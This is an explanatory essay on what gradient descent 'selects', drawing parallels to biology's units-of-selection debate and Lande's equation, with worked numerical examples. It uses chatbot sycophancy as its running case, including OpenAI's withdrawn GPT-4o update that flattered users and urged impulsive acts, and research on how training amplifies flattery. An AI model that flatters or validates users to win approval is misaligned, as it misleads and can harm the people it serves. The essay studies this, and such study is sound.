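# What gradient descent selects: parameters, features or behaviours

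## How does training change a model, and what could it be said to select?

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers choose a numerical measure of how good the network's outputs are, then change the network's internal numbers, a little at a time, in the direction that improves the measure. People often borrow a term from evolution and say that training "selected" a behaviour, a way of reasoning or a goal. Biologists have argued for decades over whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. A similar question arises for gradient descent, because the measure applies to the outputs but training changes the internal numbers.

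One useful example is sycophancy, which is what researchers call excessive agreement with a user or flattery of one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

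### Parameters, objective and gradient

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in text as a list of numbers, applies many layers of simple arithmetic and produces a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program writes a reply by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Most of them are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. Training changes only the parameters. The network also computes intermediate numbers, called activations, for each input, and training affects these only by changing the parameters.

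The *training objective* is the quantity that training improves. Engineers state it as a loss to lower or a reward to raise, and negating one gives the other.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly and all the others stayed where they were. Moving every parameter against its entry lowers the loss, which gives the update rule:

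new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

In symbols this is θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the whole list of parameters, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η a small positive number that engineers choose. One application of the rule, called a *gradient step*, changes all the parameters slightly at once, in the direction that most reduces the loss for a given distance moved. In plain gradient descent, this is the straight-line distance between the old and new parameters. Other optimisers, such as the widely used Adam, rescale the step separately for each parameter, which amounts to measuring distance differently and gives a somewhat different direction. In practice engineers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples, take a step, and repeat this many thousands of times.

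### One step with two parameters

A simple example is a chatbot that chooses only whether to open its reply with praise. Its input, *x*, is the number of times the user's message mentions their own work. The model has two parameters, *a* and *b*. It computes a score, *s* = *ax* + *b*, and converts it into a probability of praise, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At the start of training, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = −0.6. If the message mentions the user's work twice, *s* = 0.3 × 2 − 0.6 = 0, and *p* is 50%.

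The training data pair this message with a plain reply that contains no praise. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that reply, −ln(1 − *p*), which comes to 0.693. Differentiating gives *px* = 1.0 as the gradient entry for *a* and *p* = 0.5 as the entry for *b*. With a step size of 0.2:

- new *a* = 0.3 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.1
- new *b* = −0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7

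The score for the same message is now 0.1 × 2 − 0.7 = −0.5. The probability of praise has fallen to 38% and the loss to 0.474. If the slope had stayed constant, the loss would have dropped by 0.25 (the step size times the sum of the gradient's squared entries). It dropped by 0.219 because the slope changes along the way. A gradient is accurate only near the current parameters, so steps have to be small.

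The step also affected messages that never mention the user's own work. For these, *x* is 0, so the probability of praise depends only on *b*. That probability fell from 35% to 33%, although no such message entered the loss. Side effects like this are normal in a large network, because almost every parameter takes part in a great many calculations.

### What each stage of training scores

Developers train a language model in stages. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they start from random parameters, use pretraining to produce a base model, and then adapt that model in post-training.

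Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts an enormous body of existing text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as the sum over all positions of log P(next token | all earlier tokens), averaged over the texts. A flattering reply counts as a good prediction wherever a person in the text flattered someone.

Fine-tuning on examples, or supervised fine-tuning, still uses log-probabilities but trains on different text. Developers collect prompts with suitable replies, and the objective becomes the sum of log P(reply | prompt) over those pairs. The two-parameter step above was a supervised fine-tuning step.

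In reinforcement learning, the model writes the replies itself and a scoring rule rates them. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares this objective with that of fine-tuning, which adds up the log-probabilities of given replies. Reinforcement learning instead adds up, over prompts, the average reward of replies drawn from the model's own probabilities. The reward may come from a mechanical check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. It may also come from human preferences, usually through a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons of replies to predict which they would prefer.

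A thumbs-up has no slope with respect to a weight, so the training program usually takes the direction in parameter space that would make the reply more probable and scales it by the reward. Suppose the toy model, with its original parameters, produces a reply that opens with praise, and the user gives it a reward of 1. The gradient of ln *p* is (1 − *p*)*x* = 1.0 for *a* and 1 − *p* = 0.5 for *b*. These are the same two numbers as in the fine-tuning step, with the sign reversed. The program now steps uphill, because the aim is to increase the reward. The step changes *a* to 0.5 and *b* to −0.5, which raises the probability of praise from 50% to 62%. A reward of 0 would have left the parameters unchanged, and a reward of 2 would have doubled the step.

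This holds well beyond the toy example. In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) wrote the gradients of supervised fine-tuning and a range of reinforcement learning algorithms as a product of the same four factors. Three vary between algorithms: a mask that switches off unstable updates, a reweighting by an inverse probability, and an estimate of how good the reply was, which is 1 for supervised fine-tuning. The fourth, the gradient of the reply's probability, is the same in every algorithm they list and carries the signal to the weights. Pretraining fits the pattern too, since it also raises the log-probability of given text.

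So in each stage the score affects the model only by changing its parameters. Saying that a model "receives" reward can mislead, because in the ordinary set-up the training program computes the reward after the reply is finished, and the network never gets it as an input. The program uses the reward to adjust the parameters, so the next reply comes from a slightly different network.

The GPT-4o update went through the same stages. OpenAI took a base model, fine-tuned it on replies written by people or existing models, and then ran reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. One of the new signals used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. According to the company's early assessment, the changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because this assessment was made afterwards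 and several things changed at once, it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training against a learned reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-reward replies that the model already tends to write. Human ratings seem to meet this condition in some cases but not others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences between chatbot replies and found that the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. On this evidence, the pressure towards flattery is present for some topics and ways of collecting ratings, and weak or absent for others.

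### Behaviour, feature and circuit

A *behaviour* is a measurable tendency of the model's outputs, such as the share of replies to a fixed set of prompts that contain flattery. Measuring it requires a rule for which replies count, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses two. A reply counts as sycophantic praise if it contains exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the user is right. It counts as sycophantic agreement if it repeats a user's false claim even though the model gives the correct answer to a neutral question. In an example that meets both rules, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5."

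A *feature* is a property of the input or context that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed this definition in *Zoom In*, based on work on image networks, where they found, for instance, neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. They used "direction" to mean a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. They also claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, but presented this claim as deliberately speculative.

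Vennemeyer and colleagues found a direction for praise by averaging the model's activations on replies with praise and subtracting the average on replies without it. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs, a technique known as steering, made praise more frequent. The direction for praise was almost at right angles to the direction for agreement, and steering along either one barely changed the other behaviour. Praise and agreement, which users would call a single habit of flattery, therefore correspond to at least two features.

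Conversely, near-identical outputs can have different internal sources. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier given only the replies identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the three modes were perfectly separable in the activations from layer 14 onward.

A *circuit* is a set of connected parameters that together carry out one computation. Olah and colleagues described it as a part of the network made up of some features and the weights between them. Later studies often trace larger pieces, such as attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found a small set of heads in each of twelve models that carries a signal marking a statement as false, both when the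 model evaluates the statement in isolation and when a user presses it to agree. Silencing those heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads reduce sycophantic agreement, but they are not where the model stores its factual knowledge. When Meta revised the post-training of one of its Llama models, sycophancy fell tenfold but the circuit remained.

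Finding a direction that changes a behaviour is easier than finding the machinery that normally produces it, and the direction may be only a minor cause of the behaviour. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) took a sycophancy direction in the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and looked for the connections upstream and downstream of it. Downstream, 2,998 connections were enough to carry about 92% of the effect of steering to the output. Upstream, where the network builds up its own value along the direction, the largest set they tried had 14,656 connections and recovered 77%, short of the 85% they required. They also ran the model under a sycophantic instruction and replaced only its value along the direction with the value from a matched non-sycophantic run. This accounted for less than a third of the difference in behaviour between the two runs.

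### Three readings of "training selected flattery"

Training scores a model's outputs and changes its parameters, but explanations of the finished model usually refer instead to its features or to something like motives, as when someone says a chatbot flatters because it wants to please. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, defend a careful version of this kind of explanation. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits then explain much of what users see. As part of their evidence, they cite a feature that is strongly active on ordinary text in which people are sycophantic, and that also makes the Assistant sycophantic when researchers inject it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

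"Training selected flattery" can therefore mean at least three things. It can mean that training arrived at parameter values under which the model flatters. This is true of any trained model that flatters, whatever the reason, so it explains very little. It can also mean that flattering replies became more common because they scored better than replies that were otherwise alike. This is a claim about the objective, and someone could check it by varying only the flattery in a reply and watching the score. Finally, it can mean that something inside the model, such as a praise direction, a circuit or an ingratiating character, grew stronger because it contributed to replies that scored well. Scores alone cannot settle whether this happened, and the Llama case shows the risk of inferring it from behaviour.

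The readings can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose users reward warm replies and are indifferent to praise, but the parameters that make replies warmer also make praise more likely. Praise will become more common, and could do so even if users mildly disliked it. Training has settled on parameters that produce praise, but it has not favoured praise for its effect on the score. Whether it has strengthened a feature for praise depends on whether the network represents warmth and praise separately, which we can't tell from the users' ratings or the replies.

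## What did biologists mean by the unit of selection?

Praise can become more common in training because it shares parameters with warmth. Similarly, a biological trait can spread because the genes behind it also affect something useful, which breeders call a correlated response. Biologists call their dispute over genes, organisms and groups the problem of the unit of selection. Part of the dispute was about facts, such as how often whole groups die out, but much of the rest arose because people used "unit of selection" to mean different things.

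### Lewontin's three conditions

Darwin described natural selection as something that happens to organisms. Fast deer escape predators more often than slow deer, leave more offspring and pass on some of their speed. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The Units of Selection* (1970), reduced this account to three conditions:

- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
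- Different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
- Parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more (heritable fitness).

A population that meets all three will evolve. Lewontin noted that inheritance could be genetic or cultural, and that selection does not require scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Besides organisms, the "individuals" could also be molecules, cells, populations or species, provided they vary, reproduce and resemble their parents.

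Selection can therefore operate at several levels, sometimes in opposite directions. Lewontin's example was the *t* allele in house mice (an allele is one variant of a gene). In a male with one copy of *t*, about 85% of the effective sperm carry it, instead of the usual 50%, so selection among sperm increases *t*. Males with two copies are sterile, so selection among mice reduces it. Mice also live in small groups in which one or two males do most of the breeding. If those males all have two copies, the group dies out, so selection among groups also reduces *t*. Lewontin judged all three effects to be powerful and roughly equal.

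He also described the myxoma virus, which Australia introduced to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but it became milder over the following years. A milder virus had no advantage over others in the same rabbit. But mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits and do not bite dead ones, so the viral population in a rabbit that died quickly had little time to spread.

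Lewontin thought such cases were real but that selection among populations was usually weak. The speed of evolution depends on how faithfully units pass on their differences and how quickly they turn over. Populations usually last for many animal lifetimes, so selection within them tends to outpace selection among them.

### The case for the gene

In the early 1960s some biologists explained animal behaviour by its benefit to the group. V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food. But an animal that bred without restraint would leave more offspring than its neighbours, and its descendants would come to dominate the population.

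George Williams attacked this style of explanation in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He argued that selection among individuals accounted for many of the supposed group benefits, and that selection through relatives accounted for others. An alarm call can spread, for example, if it protects the caller's young, who are likely to carry the same genes. Williams also saw no good evidence that animals regulate their numbers at all. He contrasted a fleet herd of deer with a herd of fleet deer. If each deer is fast because fast deer survive, the herd's speed is a by-product of selection among individuals.

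Williams then argued that even an organism is too short-lived to be the unit of selection, because sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes. Suppose a deer inherited ten alleles from its mother, each on a different chromosome. Each of its offspring has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting any one of these copies, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of inheriting all ten. The combination soon disappears, whereas a single allele can persist, as a series of copies, for thousands of generations, long enough for small differences in success to add up.

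Richard Dawkins extended the argument in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He used the word "replicator" for anything that copies itself or is copied by other machinery, and "vehicle" for the bodies that house replicators and help them spread. He argued that a single gene can be credited with success even though genes only work in teams, and compared genes to rowers competing for places in a boat. If a coach keeps shuffling the crews and racing them, the better rowers will be in the winning boat more often, even though no rower races alone.

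Stephen Jay Gould objected that predators and diseases act on bodies, so selection cannot "see" genes. Dawkins accepted the point about bodies. In his 1982 replies, quoted in Elisabeth Lloyd's *Units and Levels of Selection* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005, revised 2024), he wrote that selection acts most immediately on the effects of genes, and that replicator survival and vehicle selection are "two aspects of the same process". He regarded the choice between groups and organisms as a factual question about where selection is most effective. His own claim was about what the term "unit of selection" should mean. He thought it should refer to the thing that survives in the long run and for whose benefit adaptations exist, and only replicators met that description.

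### Replicators, interactors and two further roles

In 1980 the philosopher David Hull gave separate names to two of the roles that biologists had been combining. A *replicator* passes on its structure directly when it is copied. An *interactor* interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, and its success affects how many copies its replicators leave. Hull defined selection as the process in which differences in the survival and multiplication of interactors cause differences in the perpetuation of replicators. In the deer example, the deer are interactors and their genes are replicators.

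Hull wanted interactors to be cohesive because he thought selection needs individuals. Prieto explains the idea in *Individuality and selection redux*: selection is a kind of sorting, and sorting can only change something if the things being sorted are reasonably discrete and differ from one another.

Whether selection also needs replicators is less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins considered them indispensable, while other accounts require only reproduction. Lewontin's conditions fit the other accounts, since they require offspring to resemble their parents but do not require anything to be copied exactly.

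Lloyd added two more roles to Hull's pair, which gives four questions about any case of selection:

- What passes on its structure? This is the replicator or, more broadly, the reproducer.
- What interacts with the environment as a whole? This is the interactor.
- What carries the adaptation? Lloyd calls this the manifestor of adaptation.
- What benefits in the long run? This is the beneficiary.

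A honeybee's barbed sting shows how biologists can agree on the facts and still disagree about "the" unit of selection. Using the sting kills the bee but helps to protect the colony. Genes pass on the structure, and colonies with better defences survive more often, so the colony is an interactor. *Units of Selection* (Suárez and Lloyd, 2023) also treats the colony as the carrier of the adaptation, because a sting that kills the bee makes sense as a design only for the colony. Dawkins would name the genes as the beneficiary.

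"Adaptation" is ambiguous too. When pollution darkened the trees in parts of England, dark peppered moths became more common because birds found them harder to see. Dark moths existed already, and only their frequency changed. In Darwin's finches, by contrast, repeated rounds of selection produced beak shapes that the ancestral population did not have. Some biologists call both results adaptations. Others, including Williams, reserve the word for accumulated design like the finches' beaks.

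Lloyd argues that this ambiguity distorted the dispute over groups. Both Wynne-Edwards and Williams took group selection to require adaptations that belonged to groups. But groups can be interactors without such adaptations, as long as their traits make some groups do better than others. Poultry breeding shows how strong the effect can be. Breeders who selected individual hens for egg-laying had raised production by only about 1%, partly because the hens attacked one another. When they instead selected groups of hens that got along, production rose by up to 60% in six generations. Because people chose the groups, the result shows that group selection can work quickly but is little evidence of how often it happens in the wild.

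Gould and Lloyd (1999) went further in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*. They said biologists had made an advance by recognising interactors, not replicators, as the causal unit of selection. Their claim rests on an argument about causation, and the clearest version of it concerns a human blood disease.

### The bookkeeping objection

Lewontin and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982) against explaining evolution by comparing the fitnesses of individual alleles. Genes are replicators, so each allele can be given a fitness, but these numbers, they wrote, can record a change correctly without identifying its cause. The philosopher William Wimsatt had made a similar complaint in 1980, and critics of the gene-centred view often call such numbers "bookkeeping".

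Their main example was the sickle-cell gene. People inherit one copy from each parent, and each copy is either the common allele A or the sickle allele S. Two copies of S cause sickle-cell anaemia, which is often fatal without treatment. One copy of each gives considerable protection against malaria. In a region with malaria, the chances of surviving to adulthood, relative to the best type, might be 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

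Let *q* be the frequency of S among all the copies in the population. If people mate at random, the partner of any given copy is S with probability *q* and A with probability 1 − *q*. Averaging over partners gives each allele a fitness:

average fitness of S = (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8*q*

average fitness of A = (1 − *q*) × 0.9 + *q* × 1 = 0.9 + 0.1*q*

S spreads when its average is higher than A's and declines when it is lower. The averages are equal when 0.9*q* = 0.1, so *q* is 1/9, or about 0.11.

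| Frequency of S | Average fitness of A | Average fitness of S | Frequency of S in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.901 | 0.992 | 0.011 |
| 0.111 | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.111 |
| 0.300 | 0.930 | 0.760 | 0.259 |

At the equilibrium, a cohort of 8,100 babies would contain 6,400 with AA, 1,600 with AS and 100 with SS. Of these, 5,760, 1,600 and 20 would survive, so 640 people with AA and 80 with SS would die as a result of their genotype. S would account for 1,800 of the 16,200 copies before the deaths and 1,640 of the 14,760 copies after them, which is one ninth both times. The frequencies stay the same because the two alleles have the same average fitness. Selection keeps them there, but someone who looked only at the alleles' frequencies and average fitnesses would conclude that there was no selection. If malaria disappeared and the fitness of AA rose to 1, S would start to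 decline.

The equilibrium also shows how Lewontin's conditions separate selection from evolution. He pointed out in 1970 that the fitness of parents and offspring is uncorrelated at this kind of equilibrium. With these numbers, the children of AA, AS and SS survivors all have an average fitness of 0.911. The population varies and its members differ in fitness, but fitness is not heritable, so the population does not change.

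Sober and Lewontin's deeper point was that a genuine cause should not help in some contexts and harm in others. Replacing A with S raises a person's fitness from 0.9 to 1 if the other copy is A, but lowers it from 1 to 0.2 if the other copy is S. At equilibrium these effects average to zero (8/9 × 0.1 − 1/9 × 0.8). By that standard, the cause of survival is the pair of alleles a person has, not S itself. They accepted that selection sometimes does act on single genes, as when an allele gets into more than its share of the sperm.

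Their standard for causes is demanding. A drug that cures most patients but harms the few who are allergic to it would fail the same test, yet most people would still say that it causes the cures. Their example strongly supports the claim that allele averages can hide selection. It gives weaker support to the claim that alleles are never causes in such cases, because that claim depends on a disputed view of causation.

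### The pluralist reply

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher answered in *The Return of the Gene* (1988) by treating the other copy of the gene as part of an allele's environment. In an A environment, an S copy has a fitness of 1 and an A copy has 0.9, while in an S environment they have 0.2 and 1. At equilibrium, S's advantage in the A environment cancels its disadvantage in the S environment. Described this way, the genes are under selection even when their frequencies stay the same.

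Biologists also average fitness over environments for whole organisms. A dark moth is safer on a sooty trunk and more exposed on a pale one, so its overall fitness depends on how many trunks of each kind the wood contains. Biologists still accept that selection acts on moths, so Sterelny and Kitcher's supporters can fairly ask why the same averaging is not acceptable for alleles.

Sterelny and Kitcher concluded that a single selection process can have several correct descriptions, and that one in terms of genes is nearly always available. In 1990 they and the philosopher Kenneth Waters called the search for the real unit of selection "muddled metaphysics". This view became known as *genic pluralism*.

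Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, replied that the pluralists had only renamed causes that other biologists had found. The *t* allele supports her argument, because a gene-level model has to include, among the allele's environments, small groups in which every breeding male is sterile. Biologists learned that such groups matter by studying groups, and the model works only because it includes that information. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2009) similarly notes that the gene's-eye view is useful but does not settle the level at which selection acts, because selection at many levels can be described that way.

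Lloyd's reply works against one of the pluralists' stronger claims, that "targets of selection" do not exist, because anyone who needs facts about groups to build a model can hardly deny that groups play a part. It is weaker against the modest claim that the finished gene-level description is also true, since a description can be accurate even if people had to study something else to arrive at it.

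### Selection of and selection for

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober used his young son's toy to illustrate what an allele's average leaves out. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom. Shaking it sorts balls of different sizes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls also happen to be green.

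The green balls in the toy are also the small balls, and they end up at the bottom because they are small. Their colour makes no difference. Sober distinguished *selection of* the objects that end up more common from *selection for* the property that causes this. In the toy there is selection of green balls and of small balls, which are the same objects, but there is selection for small size and not for being green.

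Counting the balls at the bottom cannot show whether they fell through because they were small or because they were green, since every small ball is green. Testing other balls would show that size is the cause, because a small red ball would fall through and a large green one would not. In a passage that Sober quotes, the philosopher Jerry Fodor retold the example with round red marbles and square marbles of another colour, poured through a filter with round holes. Only red marbles get through, but a round green one would have got through as well.

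The same problem arises in organisms when one gene affects several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. *From Toys to Games* uses Sober's toy to explain how such traits can spread together even though only one of them helps survival. It also criticises the wider habit of picturing natural selection as a filter. The toy's balls do not reproduce, so as a model of evolution it shows differences in survival but not heredity.

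The distinction clarifies the argument over genes. When the *t* allele or the sickle allele becomes more common, everyone agrees that there has been selection of that allele. Sober and Lewontin asked which property the selection was for. In the sickle-cell case, their answer was resistance to malaria without severe anaemia, which is a property of people with AS and not of an S allele on its own.

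It also applies to the chatbot whose users reward only warmth. Training on their ratings produces selection of praising replies, but selection for warmth.

### Where the debate stands

Biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether "unit of selection" has one meaning or several. Suárez and Lloyd defend several, although their 2023 book works with three roles and leaves out the beneficiary. They place Peter Godfrey-Smith on the other side, along with Samir Okasha's *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). Godfrey-Smith wrote in 2009 that questions about the unit "are not ambiguous". For him, the units are the members of any population, at any level, that evolves in Darwin's way.

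Biologists also have a scientific dispute that remains even when they define their terms. Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner claimed in 2007 that kin selection, which attributes helping behaviour to the genes that relatives share, can account for every model and every real case of group selection. Biologists who follow the geneticist Sewall Wright reply that the two kinds of model make different assumptions about how populations divide and mix, and sometimes make different predictions. They also prefer to measure group effects directly. One of their methods, introduced by Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth in 1987, relates each animal's fitness to both its own trait and its group's traits. If the group's traits still predict fitness after controlling for the animal's own trait, that counts as evidence for selection at the group level. Lloyd's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy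 entry reports that field studies of this kind have found such selection more often than biologists expected. Lloyd has long argued for this side, and the entry openly criticises the other.

Lloyd reads Okasha's later work as moving closer to her distinctions. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he asked when biologists may treat something as an agent with aims, as they do when they say that an animal is trying to maximise its offspring. He answered that it needs "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to a single overall goal. Being an interactor is not enough. A male mouse with one copy of *t* interacts as a whole with his environment, but that allele spreads through his sperm at the expense of his descendants' fertility.

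## How can a behaviour grow when training penalises it?

In the chatbot whose users reward warmth, training can increase praise even if users mildly dislike it, because warmth and praise share parameters. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the ratings favour or penalise each behaviour on its own, and on how much their parameters overlap. A short equation combines these factors.

### Deriving the equation

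Let *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on be measured behaviours, such as the warmth of replies and the rate of praise, that depend on the network's parameters, θ. The gradient ∇*b*ᵢ lists how fast *b*ᵢ changes as each parameter increases. Let *J* be the training objective, written here as a reward to increase, and assume for now that the parameters affect *J* only through these behaviours.

Direct selection on a behaviour, βᵢ, is the rate at which *J* changes as that behaviour increases and the others on the list stay fixed. It is positive if the objective favours the behaviour and negative if the objective penalises it.

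By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of the objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the behaviours:

∇*J* = β₁∇*b*₁ + β₂∇*b*₂ + …

A gradient step changes the parameters by Δθ = η∇*J*, where η is the step size. If the step is small, each behaviour changes by the dot product of its own gradient with Δθ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results):

Δ*b*ᵢ ≈ ∇*b*ᵢ · Δθ = η × the sum over *j* of (∇*b*ᵢ · ∇*b*ⱼ)βⱼ

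The dot products ∇*b*ᵢ · ∇*b*ⱼ form a table, *K*, called the *tangent kernel*. In matrix form the result is

Δ*b* = η*K*β

Each diagonal entry of *K* measures how easily a step can change one behaviour. Each off-diagonal entry measures the coupling between two behaviours, and is zero if no parameter affects both or if the effects of the shared parameters cancel out.

The two-parameter chatbot described earlier provides a check. The behaviours are its scores for two messages, one that mentions the user's work twice and one that doesn't mention it. Their gradients are (2, 1) and (0, 1), so *K* has 5 and 1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The training example penalised only the first score, so β = (−0.5, 0). With a step size of 0.2, the scores change by −0.5 and −0.1, the same as in the earlier step.

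The objective changes by about ηβᵀ*K*β, which equals η times the squared length of ∇*J* and so cannot be negative. A small enough step therefore never makes the objective worse. Some individual behaviours can still move against direct selection, but they cannot all do so at once, because the objective would then fall.

### A penalised behaviour that grows

Let *b*₁ be warmth and *b*₂ be praise, with these values:

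*K* = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and β = (1, −0.3)

The objective favours warmth and penalises praise about a third as strongly. Leaving out the step size, the changes are:

- warmth: 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = 0.76
- praise: 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.5

Praise grows even though the objective penalises it. The objective still improves, by 1 × 0.76 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.61.

A network with two parameters can produce these numbers. Suppose warmth depends only on the first parameter, with gradient (1, 0), and praise depends on both, with gradient (0.8, 0.6). The step is then proportional to (0.76, −0.18). Training lowers the second parameter, which reduces praise by 0.108 without affecting warmth. But it also raises the first parameter, which increases praise by 0.608.

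In this example, praise would fall at the start only if the penalty were above 0.8. In general, a penalised behaviour grows if the push it gets through its couplings exceeds the penalty times its own diagonal entry in *K*. So we can't predict whether a behaviour will decline just from knowing that the objective penalises it.

### Lande's equation

Biologists already had an equation of this form. The geneticist Russell Lande published it in 1979 for a population with several traits:

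Δ*z* = *G*β

Here Δ*z* is the change in the traits' averages from one generation to the next, and β is direct selection on each trait. The *G-matrix*, *G*, is the table of heritable variances and covariances among the traits. A positive covariance means that animals with genes for more of one trait tend to have genes for more of the other.

*Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) derives the equation by separating survival from inheritance. When some animals die, the trait averages among the survivors shift by *s*. Part of the shift in each trait comes from selection on traits correlated with it. Multiplying *s* by the inverse of *P*, the table of the traits' measured variances and covariances, removes that part and leaves β. Multiplying β by *G* then gives the change that the offspring inherit. The derivation assumes that the effects of genes add up and that offspring's traits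 depend linearly on their parents' traits.

The inherited change in a trait therefore has a direct part, which comes from selection on that trait, and an indirect part, called the correlated response, which comes from selection on other traits.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | Δ*z* = *G*β | Δ*b* = η*K*β |
| What changes | Average traits of a population | Behaviours of one network |
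| Direct selection | Effect of each trait on the logarithm of average fitness, with the others fixed | Effect of each behaviour on the objective, with the others fixed |
| Table of links | Heritable variances and covariances among individuals | Overlaps between gradients |
| Interval | One generation | One step |

*G* and *K* both turn the pressure on traits into a change, according to the variation that the population or network can express at that moment. Neither depends on which traits the environment or the objective currently favours.

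*K* is also approximately proportional to the G-matrix of an imaginary population of slightly altered networks. If we make many copies of a network and add a little independent random noise with variance σ² to every parameter, the covariance of two behaviours across the copies is, to a first approximation, σ² times their entry in *K*.

Ordinary training never creates that population. It computes the slopes of a single network, with no mating, deaths or accidental loss of rare variants. *G* and *K* also change over time for different reasons, so two systems that match for one step can develop differently over thousands. Lande's equation helps show what can happen in one step, but the kernel equation follows from the chain rule and doesn't depend on biology.

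### Correlated responses in animals

Breeding experiments give the cleanest evidence of correlated responses, because the experimenter decides which trait to select. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes one by Gerald Wilkinson on stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of stalks. For ten generations, he bred some lines from the 10 males out of 50 with the longest stalks for their body size, and other lines from the 10 with the shortest. The average ratio of stalk to body length ended up at 1.29 in males from the long-stalk lines and 1.14 in males from the short-stalk lines. The females also diverged, to 0.90 and 0.82, although he had picked them at random.

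The trait in the flies changed without direct selection. Change *against* direct selection is harder to document in the wild, but a well-known candidate comes from the medium ground finches of Daphne Major, a small Galápagos island. A drought killed most of them in 1977. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* explains that the birds ate the small seeds first, so the survivors increasingly had to crack large ones.

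*Recurrent patterns of natural selection in a population of Darwin's finches* (Price, Grant and Gibbs, 1984) found direct selection for narrower beaks in 1977 and in two later periods of high mortality, 1980 and 1982. It also found that selection commonly favoured deeper beaks and heavier birds. Deep beaks tend to be wide, so beaks could plausibly have become wider despite direct selection for narrower ones, and people sometimes cite these finches as a case where this happened. But the correlation between depth and width also makes the direct effect of width hard to measure. In finches from 2004–05, Grant (2006) reported correlations of 0.861 in males and 0.946 in females, too high to separate the two traits' effects on survival.

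LibreTexts reports both the direct selection on beak length and the later change in it. Researchers measured 634 birds in 1976, and only 15% survived to 1977.

| Trait | Direct selection | Average in 1976 | Average in the next generation (1978) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (g) | +0.477 | 16.06 | 17.13 |
| Beak length (mm) | −0.144 | 10.63 | 10.95 |
| Beak depth (mm) | +0.528 | 9.21 | 9.70 |

Lande's equation shows how beak length could increase. LibreTexts lists a genetic correlation of 0.95 between beak length and weight, and 0.90 between beak length and depth. Combined with the traits' heritabilities, these figures imply that direct selection on length would have reduced it by about 0.10 standard deviations, while selection on weight would have added 0.34 and selection on depth 0.35, for a net increase of about 0.6. This calculation leaves out width and the other traits measured, so it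 illustrates the mechanism but isn't a proper forecast.

However, the penalty on length was weak, and according to CSHL Press there was no evidence of selection on length. We can safely conclude that the finches' beaks became longer without direct selection for length, but it is uncertain whether they did so despite selection against it.

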